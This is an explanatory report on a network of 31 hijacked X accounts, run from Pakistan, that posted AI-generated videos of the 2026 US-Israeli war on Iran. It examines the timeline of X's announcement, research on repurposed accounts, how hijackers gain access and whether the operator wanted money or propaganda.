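# The Pakistan-run network of 31 hijacked X accounts that posted AI videos of the Iran war

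## What did X announce in March 2026?

In early March 2026 Nikita Bier, then head of product at X, announced that the company had found one person in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI-generated videos of the US-Israeli war on Iran. All 31 were hijacked accounts with new usernames that presented them as monitors of the war.

Bier made the announcement in a three-sentence post and said more in replies to other users. Almost everything known about the network comes from that post and those replies. Newspapers in several countries repeated his statements, sometimes adding to them.

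### Bier, X and its payments

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to *AI on the frontlines*, a European Broadcasting Union round-up of its members' fact-checking. Iran responded with drone and missile attacks on Israel, several Gulf states and American bases, and within days the fighting had spread to Lebanon. People looking for news of the war went to social media, and many went to X, where officials, reporters and commentators post alongside everyone else.

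Bier had been X's head of product for about eight months. He joined in July 2025 with a reputation for building viral apps for teenagers, according to The Next Web's *X's head of product Nikita Bier is stepping down after a year* (2026). Facebook bought the first, an anonymous polling app called tbh, in 2017, and the chat company Discord bought the second, Gas, in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Bier had asked Elon Musk, X's owner, for the job in a public post in 2022. He left it in August 2026 and stayed on as an adviser. Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* described him as the public face of many of X's changes. One of those was "About this account", a feature introduced in November 2025 that shows where an account is based and other facts about its history. Bier tended to announce such changes himself in short posts and argue with users underneath,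 and he announced the news of the 31 accounts the same way.

Bier blamed most of the fake war videos on X's payments to some users. Through Creator Revenue Sharing, which ran from July 2023 to September 2026, X paid users according to the attention their posts attracted. To join, users needed X Premium, a paid subscription that gives a blue check mark and extra visibility in other people's timelines, and enough impressions (the number of times their posts were shown to users). Three years after the launch, X was still keeping the payment formula secret, according to Indicator's *Briefing*, a newsletter about digital deception.

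X relies on its users for corrections. Through Community Notes, users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears under the post only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. This requirement is meant to keep partisans from voting down whatever they dislike, but it also leaves many accurate notes unseen, as happened in the first days of the war.

### The wave of fakes

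The 31 accounts posted a small part of the AI-generated content about the war. Copeland reported in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, had found many AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images of the war, which together had hundreds of millions of views.

One video appeared to show missiles hitting Tel Aviv, with explosions in the background. BBC Verify found it in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times across several platforms. Some people on X asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, whether the video was real, and in many cases Grok wrongly answered that it was. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic* describes what is probably the same clip. The cars in the street have shapes that no real car has, and an off-camera voice says "Tel Aviv, I can't believe this",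 which sounds contrived.

Another fake, viewed tens of millions of times, showed the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai in flames while a crowd ran towards it. People had real reasons to be frightened, since Iranian drones and missiles were reaching Dubai and had struck a terminal at its airport. Genuine videos of smoke near the tower were also circulating, so viewers could not dismiss the fake just because it was dramatic.

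People faked war footage before AI video existed. According to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026), people had for a decade responded to each new conflict by sharing the same three clips from Arma 3, a military simulation game, or old footage from another war. Someone who reuses footage has to find a clip that roughly fits, and viewers may recognise it. With a text-to-video tool, the user can instead type a description of a scene and get a new clip to match, without a camera, source footage or editing skill. Timothy Graham, who studies digital media at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that work which once needed professional video production "can now be done in minutes".

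During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, PolitiFact could still spot some fakes because Google's video model Veo 3 produced at most eight seconds at a time, so longer videos had to be stitched together from short clips. Some clips also carried a visible watermark, though users could crop it out. By March 2026, BBC Verify's list of popular tools included Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese app Seedance, and Grok. Victoire Rio, who runs the technology policy non-profit What To Fix, said that getting videos from these tools onto social media can now be almost fully automated. If she is right, one person could have filled 31 accounts without much work.

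Other researchers measured parts of the wave, and their figures differ because they cover different material. Chopra (2026), in *'Narrative war'*, reported for the news agency AFP that the watchdog NewsGuard had counted more than 21.9 million views on X alone by 4 March for fabricated visuals that made Iran look more menacing than it was. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, used Community Notes to find 11 posts with AI fakes about the war that eventually carried a visible note, and those posts had over 36 million views. Posts with another 38 proposed notes, which lacked the ratings to appear, had more views, at 47 million. BBC Verify's total is far higher than either count, but it includes satellite images and platforms other than X.

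Bier gave no view total for the 31 accounts. The closest comparison came later and concerns different people. *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, traced two pro-Iranian networks of roughly 20 accounts each. Their posts drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war. A few dozen accounts can therefore reach a very large audience, but nobody outside X can say whether these 31 did.

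### What Bier wrote

According to the post, X had found "a guy in Pakistan that was managing 31 accounts posting AI war videos" the night before. All of the accounts "were hacked", and their usernames had been changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or "some derivative". X was getting "much faster at detecting this" and was also "eliminating the incentive".

In replies, Bier said the motive was money rather than politics, and that X had recently caught a set of "IDF Girl" accounts, named for the Israeli army and also run from Pakistan.

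Some coverage added details that may be true but did not come from Bier's post. Bier wrote that the man was managing hacked accounts, but did not say that he had hacked them himself or which side the videos favoured. According to NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos*, the man hacked the accounts himself and used them to push "pro-Iran content". Both details also appear in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026), an entry in its public log of AI incidents with an AI-written summary.

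### The sequence, and when "last night" was

The events ran over eight days:

- Friday 27 February: someone changes the usernames of the 31 accounts, by Bier's account.
- Saturday 28 February: the United States and Israel begin their strikes. Iran hits back, and real videos show drones and missiles striking the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.
- Sunday 1 March: a fabricated satellite picture of heavy damage to the Bahrain base starts to spread, helped by the state-linked Tehran Times. BBC Verify later matches it to a genuine image from February 2025, with three parked vehicles in exactly the same places.
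- Monday 2 March: in the evening, American time, X probably finds the man in Pakistan.
- Tuesday 3 March: in the morning, American time, Bier announces that X will suspend users from Creator Revenue Sharing for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so. Probably later the same day, he posts about the 31 accounts.
- Wednesday 4 March: newspapers in South Asia report the finding. The BBC Verify journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh writes that the war may already have set a record for viral AI fakes in a conflict.
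- Friday 6 March: the Indian news agency IANS carries the post in full, in IANS's *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts*. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact publishes the first version of Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026), a running guide to false posts about the conflict.

The entries for 2 and 3 March are hard to settle because reports give different days for Bier's post. The copy embedded in The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) is dated Wednesday, 4 March. *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026), a report by the Indian outlet ThePrint, also dates Bier's statement to Wednesday. But in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, Tress, The Times of Israel's New York correspondent, places the announcements on Tuesday.

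Time zones are enough to explain this. If the embedded date follows Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), Bier posted no earlier than midnight UTC at the start of 4 March, which was 4 p.m. on Tuesday in California. *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts* (Kanchwala, 2026), stamped 4 p.m. Indian time on 4 March (10:30 UTC), quotes the post, so Bier posted no later than that. Throughout those ten and a half hours it was Wednesday in India and Pakistan, but it was still Tuesday in New York for the first five hours and in California for the first eight. A post on Tuesday afternoon or evening, California time, therefore fits Tress, ThePrint and the embedded copy. If the embedded date follows Pakistani time instead, the earliest possible time is 11 a.m. on Tuesday in California, and the conclusion is the same.

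According to BBC Verify, Bier said on Tuesday that 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization". But a reply written after the post would have appeared on Wednesday in London, which is on UTC in early March. BBC Verify may have used the American date, or Bier may have made the remark earlier in a different conversation. IANS describes it as a reply to "another post".

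X announced the new payment rule at 16:40 UTC on 3 March 2026, or 8:40 a.m. in California. exchange4media's *X to suspend creator revenue sharing for posting undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) links to the announcement post, and the time can be calculated from the post's ID number in that link. X builds each ID from the time of posting, and removing the last 22 binary digits leaves the number of milliseconds since a fixed point in November 2010.

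X probably found the operator on the night of Monday 2 March, which was already Tuesday morning in Pakistan. This reading of "last night" assumes that Bier was keeping American hours and wrote on Tuesday afternoon or evening. "Last night" would mean Tuesday night only if Bier wrote after midnight in California, and Tress's date would then be wrong by a day. If Monday is right, X found the network about three days after the usernames changed and some hours before Bier announced the payment rule.

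Kanchwala wrote that the discovery prompted the new rule. The order of events is consistent with that, but Bier's post about the rule doesn't mention Pakistan or hacked accounts. Silverman and Mantzarlis suggested, half-seriously, that the trigger was the American businessman Grant Cardone, who had shared an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's invitation to label it. Fakes were coming from many sources that week, so X may have had more than one reason for the rule.

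The other date in the post, 27 February, is when the 31 accounts were renamed "Iran War Monitor", the day before the war began. Whoever renamed them did not necessarily know that an attack was coming. Bier gave no time or time zone for the change, and 27 February in California lasted until 11:30 a.m. on the 28th in Tehran, so if he was using California dates, the renaming may have followed the first strikes. Even if it came earlier, Iran was already in the news. Chopra noted that American envoys had been negotiating with the Iranians in Geneva two days before the attack, and anyone looking for a subject that would draw attention could have chosen a war with Iran without knowing that one was about to begin.

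## What is known about the 31 accounts and their operator?

Bier said in his post that one man in Pakistan ran 31 hacked accounts, that their usernames changed on 27 February, and that they posted AI-generated videos of the war. X could check these claims against its own records, but nobody outside the company can, because Bier didn't name any of the accounts and nobody seems to have identified one since.

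There is no public list of the 31 accounts' usernames, and there are no archived posts, view counts or named victims. An outside researcher would need a username to look for archived copies of an account's page, work out its earlier name, contact the previous owner, watch the videos and add up their views. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) did this sort of work on the two pro-Iranian networks it studied. In the larger one, which had 23 accounts, it found that 80% had changed their usernames at least once since the war began. ISD's data had gaps because X was removing accounts while the researchers were collecting them.

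The remaining evidence is Bier's statement. He was in a position to know, and details like the exact number and the date suggest that he was passing on an internal finding. He had an interest in showing that X catches people, but the post was not especially flattering to X. It revealed that one person had been running 31 hijacked accounts, and Bier blamed X's own payments for it. The outline is probably right, but the details are less certain, and newspapers stated some of them more firmly than he did.

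### One person in Pakistan

Bier called the operator "a guy" and gave no name, age or town. A platform's records show devices, connections and logins. One phone logging in to all 31 accounts would suggest that one person runs them, but would not rule out a few people sharing an office.

According to ThePrint, users had to verify their identity before joining X's Creator Revenue Sharing programme. If any of the 31 accounts was enrolled, X should have a name on file, although it could be that of the original owner rather than the hijacker. Bier did not say whether any of them was enrolled.

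"In Pakistan" could mean that the operator's internet connection, phone number, app store or bank was Pakistani. Any of these would usually suggest that he lived there, but none proves it. People can disguise their location with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country, and many Pakistanis have had reason to use one. X was largely inaccessible in Pakistan from the February 2024 elections until May 2025, which forced millions of people to rely on third-party tools, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Archives for May 2025* (2025), a news digest from a Pakistani rights group. But a VPN would usually make someone in Pakistan appear to be elsewhere. X could also mistakenly place someone abroad in Pakistan, but that is harder to explain unless the person wanted Pakistan to be blamed.

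Even a correct location is little help in identifying who runs an account. In *The X accounts distorting India's reality online through AI-powered fakes*, Indian fact-checkers at BOOM examined a cluster of accounts that X's "About this account" feature placed in Pakistan, but they could not tell who ran it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes accounts posing as Chinese, Russian and North Korean outlets in *Pro-Iranian X Accounts Posing as Chinese, Russian, and North Korean* (2026). X's transparency features place those accounts in West Asia, but their operators remain unidentified.

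Bier said the operator was in Pakistan but did not say he was Pakistani, though he may well be. Bier's "guy in Pakistan" became a "Pakistani operator" in the IANS headline and a "Pakistani user" in NDTV, ThePrint and the OECD log.

### Thirty-one hacked accounts

X linked 31 accounts to one another, but the operator may have had others that X missed. Bier gave the number as 31, while *X exposes Pakistan-based operator spreading AI-generated Iranian war propaganda* (Bulut, 2026) says "at least 31", which is a reasonable guess. The opinion piece also calls the accounts a "massive, coordinated campaign", which seems exaggerated for one man with 31 accounts and an unknown audience.

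The operator may have hacked the accounts himself, as NDTV and the OECD log say, but he could also have bought them from whoever did, since hijacked accounts are sometimes sold. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported on hackers who had taken over Instagram accounts with short, sought-after names, which were allegedly worth more than half a million dollars on resale. The operator of the 31 accounts can't have wanted them for their names, though, because the accounts were soon renamed.

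Some of the accounts may also have been sold by their owners rather than hacked. A sale and a hack can look alike in X's records, because in both cases a new device logs in from a new country and someone changes the email address and password. A complaint from the owner would settle the question, but Bier mentioned no complaints, and no owner appears in any of the coverage. Some owners may not know their accounts were taken, particularly if they had stopped using X.

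It is also not known when the accounts were hacked. Kanchwala, writing in the Indian newspaper the Free Press Journal, described 31 accounts "simultaneously hacked" and said they had established follower counts, but Bier dated only the change of usernames and did not mention followers. Someone could have collected the accounts over months and used them for other subjects first. The date matters for judging Bier's remark that X was getting "much faster". Kanchwala praised X for acting within days of the renaming, but if the accounts were hijacked much earlier, X had failed to notice 31 stolen accounts for all that time.

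### The videos

Nobody has published a video and shown that it came from one of the 31 accounts. Bier called the videos "AI war videos" but did not describe them. Bulut wrote that they showed fictional Iranian missile strikes on Israel, which would fit much of what was circulating that week, but gave no source.

Kanchwala linked one video to the network, saying the account that posted it "was part of the Pakistan-based network". The account claimed to belong to a journalist in northern Gaza, and the video appeared to show an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. Bier had publicly identified the video as AI-generated, made with OpenAI's Sora 2. NewsMobile's *X Removes Pakistan-Based Network Spreading AI-Generated War Footage* reports the same, but describes the video as showing a missile hitting a vessel near Tel Aviv.

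This is probably a mix-up of two things Bier posted about around the same time. ThePrint and Tress both report the Gaza account separately and do not link it to Pakistan. ThePrint also gives its username as a personal name, while Bier said that all 31 accounts had been renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something close to it. Someone could have renamed one again within a few days, but there's no evidence of that. Without the Gaza account, there is no publicly known example of what the network posted.

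Bier mentioned the "IDF Girl" accounts separately in a reply and did not say that the same man ran them. However, New Kerala's *X Cracks Down on Pakistan-Based AI War Video Network Spreading Misinformation* includes them in the same network in its summary above the IANS report.

### Renamed the day before the war

The accounts may have become "Iran War Monitor" before or after the war began, depending on the hour of the first strikes and the time zone of Bier's date. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the times of the attack at a briefing on 2 March, and Al-Monitor's *Top U.S. general outlines initial timeline of U.S. military operation in Iran* (2026) lists them. The table converts them to local time.

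| Event | UTC | California | New York | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's final order reaches US Central Command | 20:38, 27 Feb | 12:38 p.m., 27 Feb | 3:38 p.m., 27 Feb | 1:38 a.m., 28 Feb |
| US strikes begin | 06:15, 28 Feb | 10:15 p.m., 27 Feb | 1:15 a.m., 28 Feb | 11:15 a.m., 28 Feb |
| 27 February ends in California | 08:00, 28 Feb | midnight | 3:00 a.m., 28 Feb | 1:00 p.m., 28 Feb |

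The war therefore began on the evening of 27 February in California, an hour and three-quarters before midnight. In Pakistan it was late morning on Saturday. The operator could have seen the first reports and renamed all 31 accounts before 1 p.m., at a little over three minutes each, and all of this would still have happened on "Feb 27" in California.

This would be a simple explanation for the name "Iran War Monitor", but it works only if Bier was using a date from the western United States. In Texas, 27 February ended fifteen minutes before the strikes began, and in New York an hour and a quarter before. Companies often keep their server logs in UTC, and if Bier took the date from such a log, the accounts were renamed at least six hours before the first strike. If the date was in Pakistani time, they were renamed by 19:00 UTC on the 27th, more than an hour and a half before Trump's order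 reached the military.

Even then, the operator could have simply expected a war, as many people did. *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026), a Pentagon news report, describes a build-up of thousands of troops, hundreds of advanced fighter aircraft and two carrier strike groups over the previous 30 days. The phrase "Iran war" was not new either, since Israel had fought Iran in June 2025 and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

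Pakistan was also in conflict with the Afghan Taliban. Khan and Dad report in *Disinformation in Warfare in the Age of AI and Synthetic Media* that on 26 February, Pakistani users and ruling-party pages were sharing footage of the American bombing of Baghdad in 2003 as if it showed Pakistani air strikes on the Taliban. Anyone in Pakistan looking for a subject that week could see how well war footage spread.

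Guessing would also have carried little risk. Changing a username is free, and if the war had not come, the operator could have renamed all 31 accounts again. How X found the accounts also makes the guess look better than it was. In early March the company was looking for people who posted fake videos of the Iran war, so it was bound to find accounts whose owners had picked the right subject. If other people renamed their accounts that week for a crisis that never came, nobody had a reason to write about them.

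Bier may also have been imprecise about the date. He summed up the new usernames as "some derivative" of one phrase, so the date he gave may likewise be the day most of the usernames changed, or the day the first one did.

None of this suggests advance knowledge of the attack. X could narrow the possibilities by publishing the hour of the changes, but there's no sign that it has.

### Did X remove the accounts?

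Bier wrote that X had "found" the man but did not say what X then did with the accounts. Tress and IANS likewise wrote only that X had "identified" or "found" him. Oneindia's *Pakistan-Based User Ran 31 Hacked Accounts Posting AI War Videos* did the same, and also used "allegedly" and "reportedly". Kanchwala, however, wrote that X had "dismantled" the network, suspended the accounts and taken away their access to payments. NewsMobile also wrote "dismantled" and added that Bier "confirmed the takedown". New Kerala's summary says X suspended the network, while the IANS text below it says X found it.

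None of these reports cites any source for the removal except Bier's posts, so their agreement isn't extra evidence. The OECD entry, which says X took "action against these accounts", is an AI-written summary of an incident already in the news.

X probably acted, because it is hard to see why it would find 31 hijacked accounts and leave them with the hijacker. It could have suspended them, or it could have locked the man out and returned them to their owners, in which case some may still be online under their old names. Anyone with a username could check by opening the account's page.

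### Did the network cause the new payment rule?

Kanchwala, IANS and Bulut all suggested that the discovery prompted the payment rule, the last two by introducing the rule with "in response". They could be right, because X probably found the man the night before it announced the rule, although Bier's post about the 31 accounts seems to have come afterwards.

However, the rule doesn't fit this case well. As 404 Media pointed out, it doesn't stop accounts from sharing the footage; it only takes payments away from people who leave off the AI label. It seems meant for people posting from their own accounts. X hardly needed a new labeling policy to deal with someone running 31 stolen accounts, and a rule written because of him would presumably have mentioned hijacking or renaming.

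Bier linked the network to the payment rule in his post, saying that X was getting faster at detection and "also eliminating the incentive to do this". He presented the rule as a second way of tackling the same problem, but didn't say that this network led to it. ThePrint's version, that X changed the rule after a flood of AI videos and the 31 accounts were one recent case, seems the most accurate. The discovery may have added to the pressure on X or affected the timing.

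### No known arrest or official response

No Pakistani official seems to have commented on the case, and there is no public record of an arrest or an investigation. The IANS report carries an Islamabad dateline but quotes nobody there.

Pakistan's National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency could take up the case. Nukta's *Pakistan launches cyber probe into online 'anti-state campaign'* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into around 500 social media accounts over posts made during an escalation with India. But the agency believed those accounts were attacking the Pakistani state. The 31 accounts were posting about a war between other countries, and their owners could be anywhere.

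The case seems to have drawn little attention from Pakistani researchers either. Khan and Dad's report, which the Digital Rights Foundation published after mid-March, covers X's payment rule and several of the war's best-known fakes but does not mention the 31 accounts. X could have given the man's details to the police, but neither has said so.

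## Why take over existing accounts instead of opening new ones?

A new X account has no followers, no posts and a recent join date visible on its profile. Someone who hijacks an account from 2013 gets its old join date, any followers, a history of ordinary posts and perhaps a paid check mark. An account with an audience is also closer to qualifying for payments from X.

Followers are useful because new posts can appear in their timelines, and because a high follower count makes an account look established to strangers. People are also more likely to react to messages from accounts they trust, according to earlier research cited in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015). But a hijacker who renames an account gives up part of this advantage, because followers trusted the old name.

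Hijackers who want to exploit the trust people have in an account's owner keep the owner's name on it. In spring 2026, a Russian campaign took over hundreds of accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, and posted propaganda against Ukraine in the owners' names. Many of the owners were American journalists, academics and filmmakers, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026).

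*Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) argues that an old account can also get past spam filters that would hold back a new one, because many platforms judge an account partly by its creation date and follower count. The paper does not measure how much this helps. It also points out that accounts from different sources are harder to link because they are less likely to have worked together before. The man in Pakistan lost much of that advantage if, as Bier said, all 31 accounts got nearly the same name on the same day.

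### How an account changes its name and keeps its followers

Every X account has a username, a display name and a numeric ID. The username is unique and forms part of the profile's web address, and the display name appears beside it. Users can change both in the settings, but the ID stays the same for the life of the account. Fact-checkers at Alt News, an Indian site, have looked for the ID in archived pages when they suspected an account had changed its name.

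An account keeps its followers when its username changes. According to X, they "will simply see a new username" next to the profile photo. X suggests warning followers beforehand, but a hijacker has no reason to do so. The old username immediately becomes available to anyone.

X usernames can have at most 15 characters and no spaces. @IranWarMonitor fits, with 14, but only one account could have it, so the other 30 needed a variation. This is probably why Bier wrote "some derivative". All 31 could still have used "Iran War Monitor" as their display name.

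During a fact-check, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that an account had changed its username. A viral post appeared under "90_gangadhar", but the profile page showed the message "This account doesn't exist." After several refreshes, the profile opened as "90_andypycroft", apparently posing as a former Zimbabwean cricketer. The account's older posts, in Hindi or about Indian politics, were still there.

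Some platforms make it harder to rename an account unnoticed. When Elmas and colleagues did their study, Facebook logged old names and notified followers of popular accounts and pages about name changes, and Reddit did not allow name changes at all. Twitter, as X was then called, had no comparable safeguard. X has since added an "About this account" feature, but followers have to open it to see the information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune that it showed some prominent pro-Trump accounts were run from outside the United States.

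### An invented example

Suppose a birdwatcher named Helen opened the account @HedgerowHelen in 2013 and gained 2,400 followers. Helen and her account are invented, but the steps in this example follow X's rules and the cases researchers have described.

| Date | What happens | What a follower sees |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Helen posts a photo of a wren and then loses interest in X. | The wren, then nothing for years. |
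| November 2025 | A hijacker gets in and changes the password and email address. | Nothing. |
| January 2026 | The hijacker deletes the bird photos. | Nothing in the timeline. The profile still shows the followers and the 2013 join date, but no posts. |
| 27 February 2026 | The hijacker changes the username, display name, photo and description. | An unfamiliar "Iran War Monitor" among the accounts they follow. The old link to Helen's profile no longer works. |
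| 1 March 2026 | The hijacker posts an AI video of missiles hitting a city. | A dramatic clip from an account they don't remember following. |
| 3 March 2026 | X suspends the account, or locks the hijacker out and returns it to Helen. | A suspension notice, or a war monitor that starts posting about birds. |

To someone who finds the video through a repost, the profile appears to belong to a war monitor that has been on X since 2013, and nothing on it mentions birds.

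### Research on repurposed accounts

Elmas and colleagues studied how often accounts were repurposed on Twitter. A repurposed account no longer shows its old profile, so they looked for earlier copies in the Internet Archive's 1% sample of tweets, which includes a snapshot of the author's profile with each tweet. The sample ran from September 2011 to June 2020 and covered 446 million accounts, 13.3% of which had changed their username.

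Most such changes are innocent, as when someone marries and takes a new surname. The researchers counted an account as repurposed only if it took on a new identity or purpose and hid its history. They labelled thousands of changes by hand, then used some of them to train a program, called a classifier, to find other repurposed accounts.

The classifier flagged 106,548, or about 7%, of 1.57 million accounts that had at least 5,000 followers and were active in the first half of 2020. Some had changed identity more than once. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended about a fifth of the flagged accounts.

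The 7% is a rough estimate. In tests on popular accounts, the best version of the classifier caught 93% of the repurposed ones but also wrongly flagged 37% of the others. The test was hard because it used accounts that had drastically changed their names and descriptions, but the researchers still advise having an expert check each result. The figure also includes accounts that people had bought or always owned, so it doesn't show how many were hijacked.

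The study gives a good idea of which accounts are attractive. Among accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed campaigns, those later repurposed averaged 14,007 followers before the change, compared with 6,579 for others that changed usernames. The repurposed accounts had also often been dormant for a long time, although the researchers did not find this among popular accounts. Across the state-backed and popular accounts together, 32% of repurposed accounts lost old tweets around the change, compared with 5% of the rest.

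In a case resembling the Iran war accounts, a Saudi account with 90,000 followers took the name @QtrGov and spread a rumour of a coup in Qatar, with a fake video of gunshots. It had previously posted only Islamic quotations and promises to follow back anyone who followed it. The rumour drew 2,300 interactions, a modest number for an account of that size.

Some of the same researchers also studied hijackers who leave an account's identity alone. In *Lateral Astroturfing Attacks on Twitter Trending Topics*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found more than 20,000 accounts used over five months to push chosen keywords into Twitter's trending topics. Hijacked accounts tweeted the keywords and immediately deleted the tweets. For *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), the researchers interviewed 13 owners and confirmed that an attacker had partial control of their accounts. Elmas's doctoral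 thesis, *The Role of Compromised Accounts in Social Media Manipulation* (2022), is about such methods. These hijackers have to keep the owner from noticing, whereas the operator of "Iran War Monitor" changed the accounts' names openly.

Newer work on YouTube suggests that followers rarely object to a change of identity. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) tracked 4,641 channels for sale on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts. Within about five months, 1,024 had changed identity. On average, these channels kept gaining subscribers, and did so faster than the channels that stayed the same. New subscribers may have hidden the loss of some old ones, but there was no mass unsubscribing. YouTube did not penalise the change much either, as about 85% of the listed channels were still up after 200 days, whether or not they had been repurposed.

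In a separate sample of 1.4 million channels, Cuevas and colleagues estimated that about 0.25% were repurposed in roughly three months. They found AI-generated content on 6.6% of the repurposed channels and 2.2% of a comparison group.

Followers do sometimes notice when an account changes purpose. In 2022, more than 22,000 people who had followed an account for news about vaccination sites found that it had become affiliated with Paraguay's ruling party. Their complaints reached the press, and the owners removed the account within days.

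Renaming an X account can also make its past harder to trace. FinanceFeeds' *Crypto Fraud Ring Exploited War Fears on X, Says ZachXBT* describes accounts that used war fears to build an audience in early 2026, promoted a cryptocurrency token and never mentioned it again. They often changed their usernames after a campaign. The investigator ZachXBT suspected they were already gathering an audience for the next one.

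### The fake Iranian news anchor

An account from the previous Iran war shows how useful an old join date can be. On 16 June 2025 Israel bombed the headquarters of Iran's state broadcaster while the anchor Sahar Emami was on air. Emami soon returned to the studio, and the footage went viral. A blue-check account called @iamSaharEmami then began offering "ground realities" from Iran.

The PolitiFact article *An X account is impersonating an Iranian journalist* (Tuquero, 2025) investigated an account posing as Sahar Emami. A post on 19 June called it Emami's "original and real account", and another post that day drew 3 million views. The account shared several AI-generated videos, including one that showed ruined buildings and passing cars that merged into each other. By 1 July it had more than 190,000 followers, and its profile said it was "not affiliated with Sahar Emami" and carried a "commentary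 account" label, which X's impersonation rules allow.

The account had probably been renamed, although PolitiFact did not say so. It dated from October 2023, but Tuquero found no posts from before 17 June 2025, the day after the bombing. Alt News had been following the account and had screenshots of older posts that were later deleted. The account's stated location had changed from Georgia in the United States to Iran, and some posts contained abuse in Hindi. Neither investigation gives an earlier username, and there is no evidence that anyone hijacked the account. The operator may have reused an old one.

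Most of the account's followers arrived after the bombing. A famous name and a viral video were enough to attract them, so the operator had little need for an existing audience. The old account was useful because its join date made it look as though Emami had been on X for almost two years.

The Yemeni fact-checker Al-Hamdani documented another account's username changes. The account began in February 2022 as @rydan711 and went through several names before becoming "Moshi Gradi", supposedly an Israeli of Yemeni origin. It had 442 followers on 24 October 2023 and nearly 20,000 about two weeks later. Arab news outlets quoted its posts as the words of an Israeli journalist.

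### Does renaming cost an account its check mark?

When a user changes the username, display name or profile photo, X removes the blue check mark until its staff have reviewed the account. The user can't change any of them again during the review. To get the mark back, the account must show no signs of deception or spamming.

This is an obstacle for someone in a hurry. Bier didn't say whether the 31 accounts had check marks. If they did, they should have lost them on 27 February, about three days before X found the network. X gives no time limit for the review, so it may not have restored the marks by then.

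But the rule doesn't stop the account from posting. X mentions losing the mark but not the other benefits of Premium, such as higher placement for replies. A dormant account may have no mark to lose. Its hijacker can subscribe later, although X requires activity in the past 30 days, a confirmed phone number and no recent change of name or photo. A hijacker who renames the account early and waits could meet all these conditions.

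X's review isn't reliable either. @iamSaharEmami had a check mark while claiming to be the real Emami, so X's staff either approved the account under that name or never reviewed it.

### How hijackers get in

MITRE's *Compromise Accounts*, an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists sending messages that trick people into giving up their passwords and buying stolen login details as ways to take over an account. X's *Help with my compromised account* adds weak passwords, malicious apps and infected computers. Reused passwords are another common weakness, because a password leaked from one company can then open accounts elsewhere.

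Bluesky thought the accounts in the Russian campaign were probably hijacked using leaked passwords. It said in a statement reproduced by mundo1phone (2026) that most of the accounts were "older and dormant".

X did not say which route applied to the 31 accounts, or whether the operator bought them already hijacked.

### What happens to the owners

An owner may discover the hijacking only when the password stops working. In *My X Account @SolarEnergyMaps Was Hacked and Locked by an Authenticator App* (2025), the account's owner described being logged out and then asked for a code from an authenticator app that the hacker had set up. The hacker had also changed the email address. X had not replied after ten days and several support requests.

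X tells owners who can still log in to change their password, secure their email, disconnect unfamiliar apps and delete unwanted posts. Those who are locked out must file a support request from the email address linked to the account, giving their username and the date they last had access. If the hijacker has renamed the account, the owner may know only the old username, which someone else could have taken by then.

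Old accounts are especially hard to recover. X's *Help with email address access* says X can't help people who have access to neither the account's email address nor its verified phone number. Someone who signed up in 2013 with a work address and has since changed jobs could easily be in that position.

*I've regained control of my hacked X account*, from Where are the numbers, describes how an owner got their account back in March 2026, just after a formal letter threatening legal action reached X. The owner did not think the timing was a coincidence, though appeals by well-known friends may also have helped. X still classed the account as compromised and would not let the owner add a mobile number for verification. Many others hacked in the same way had not recovered their accounts.

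An owner who does get back in may find years of posts gone and fake war videos in their place. If X suspends the account instead, the owner loses it along with the hijacker. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) identified an AI-assisted network on X that very likely originated in China. The network had 130 accounts, including 27 hijacked ones posing as ordinary Australians, according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026). X suspended all 27 after the news site Crikey asked about them, but it did not answer Crikey's questions. It is unclear whether the original owners got their accounts back.

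## Was the operator after money, or spreading propaganda?

X said the operator was after money. In replies to other users, Bier blamed "broke people trying to scalp creator rev share", meaning people who wanted quick payments from Creator Revenue Sharing and would post about any popular trend. He is probably right, but he published no evidence, and the sums look surprisingly small.

According to NDTV, someone asked Bier whether anybody was paying accounts like these to post AI propaganda, and he answered that in "99 per cent of cases" people were only trying to game the payments. He was talking about such accounts in general, not these 31. He gave no data with the figure and didn't say how many accounts it covered, over what period, or how X distinguishes people who want money from people promoting a cause.

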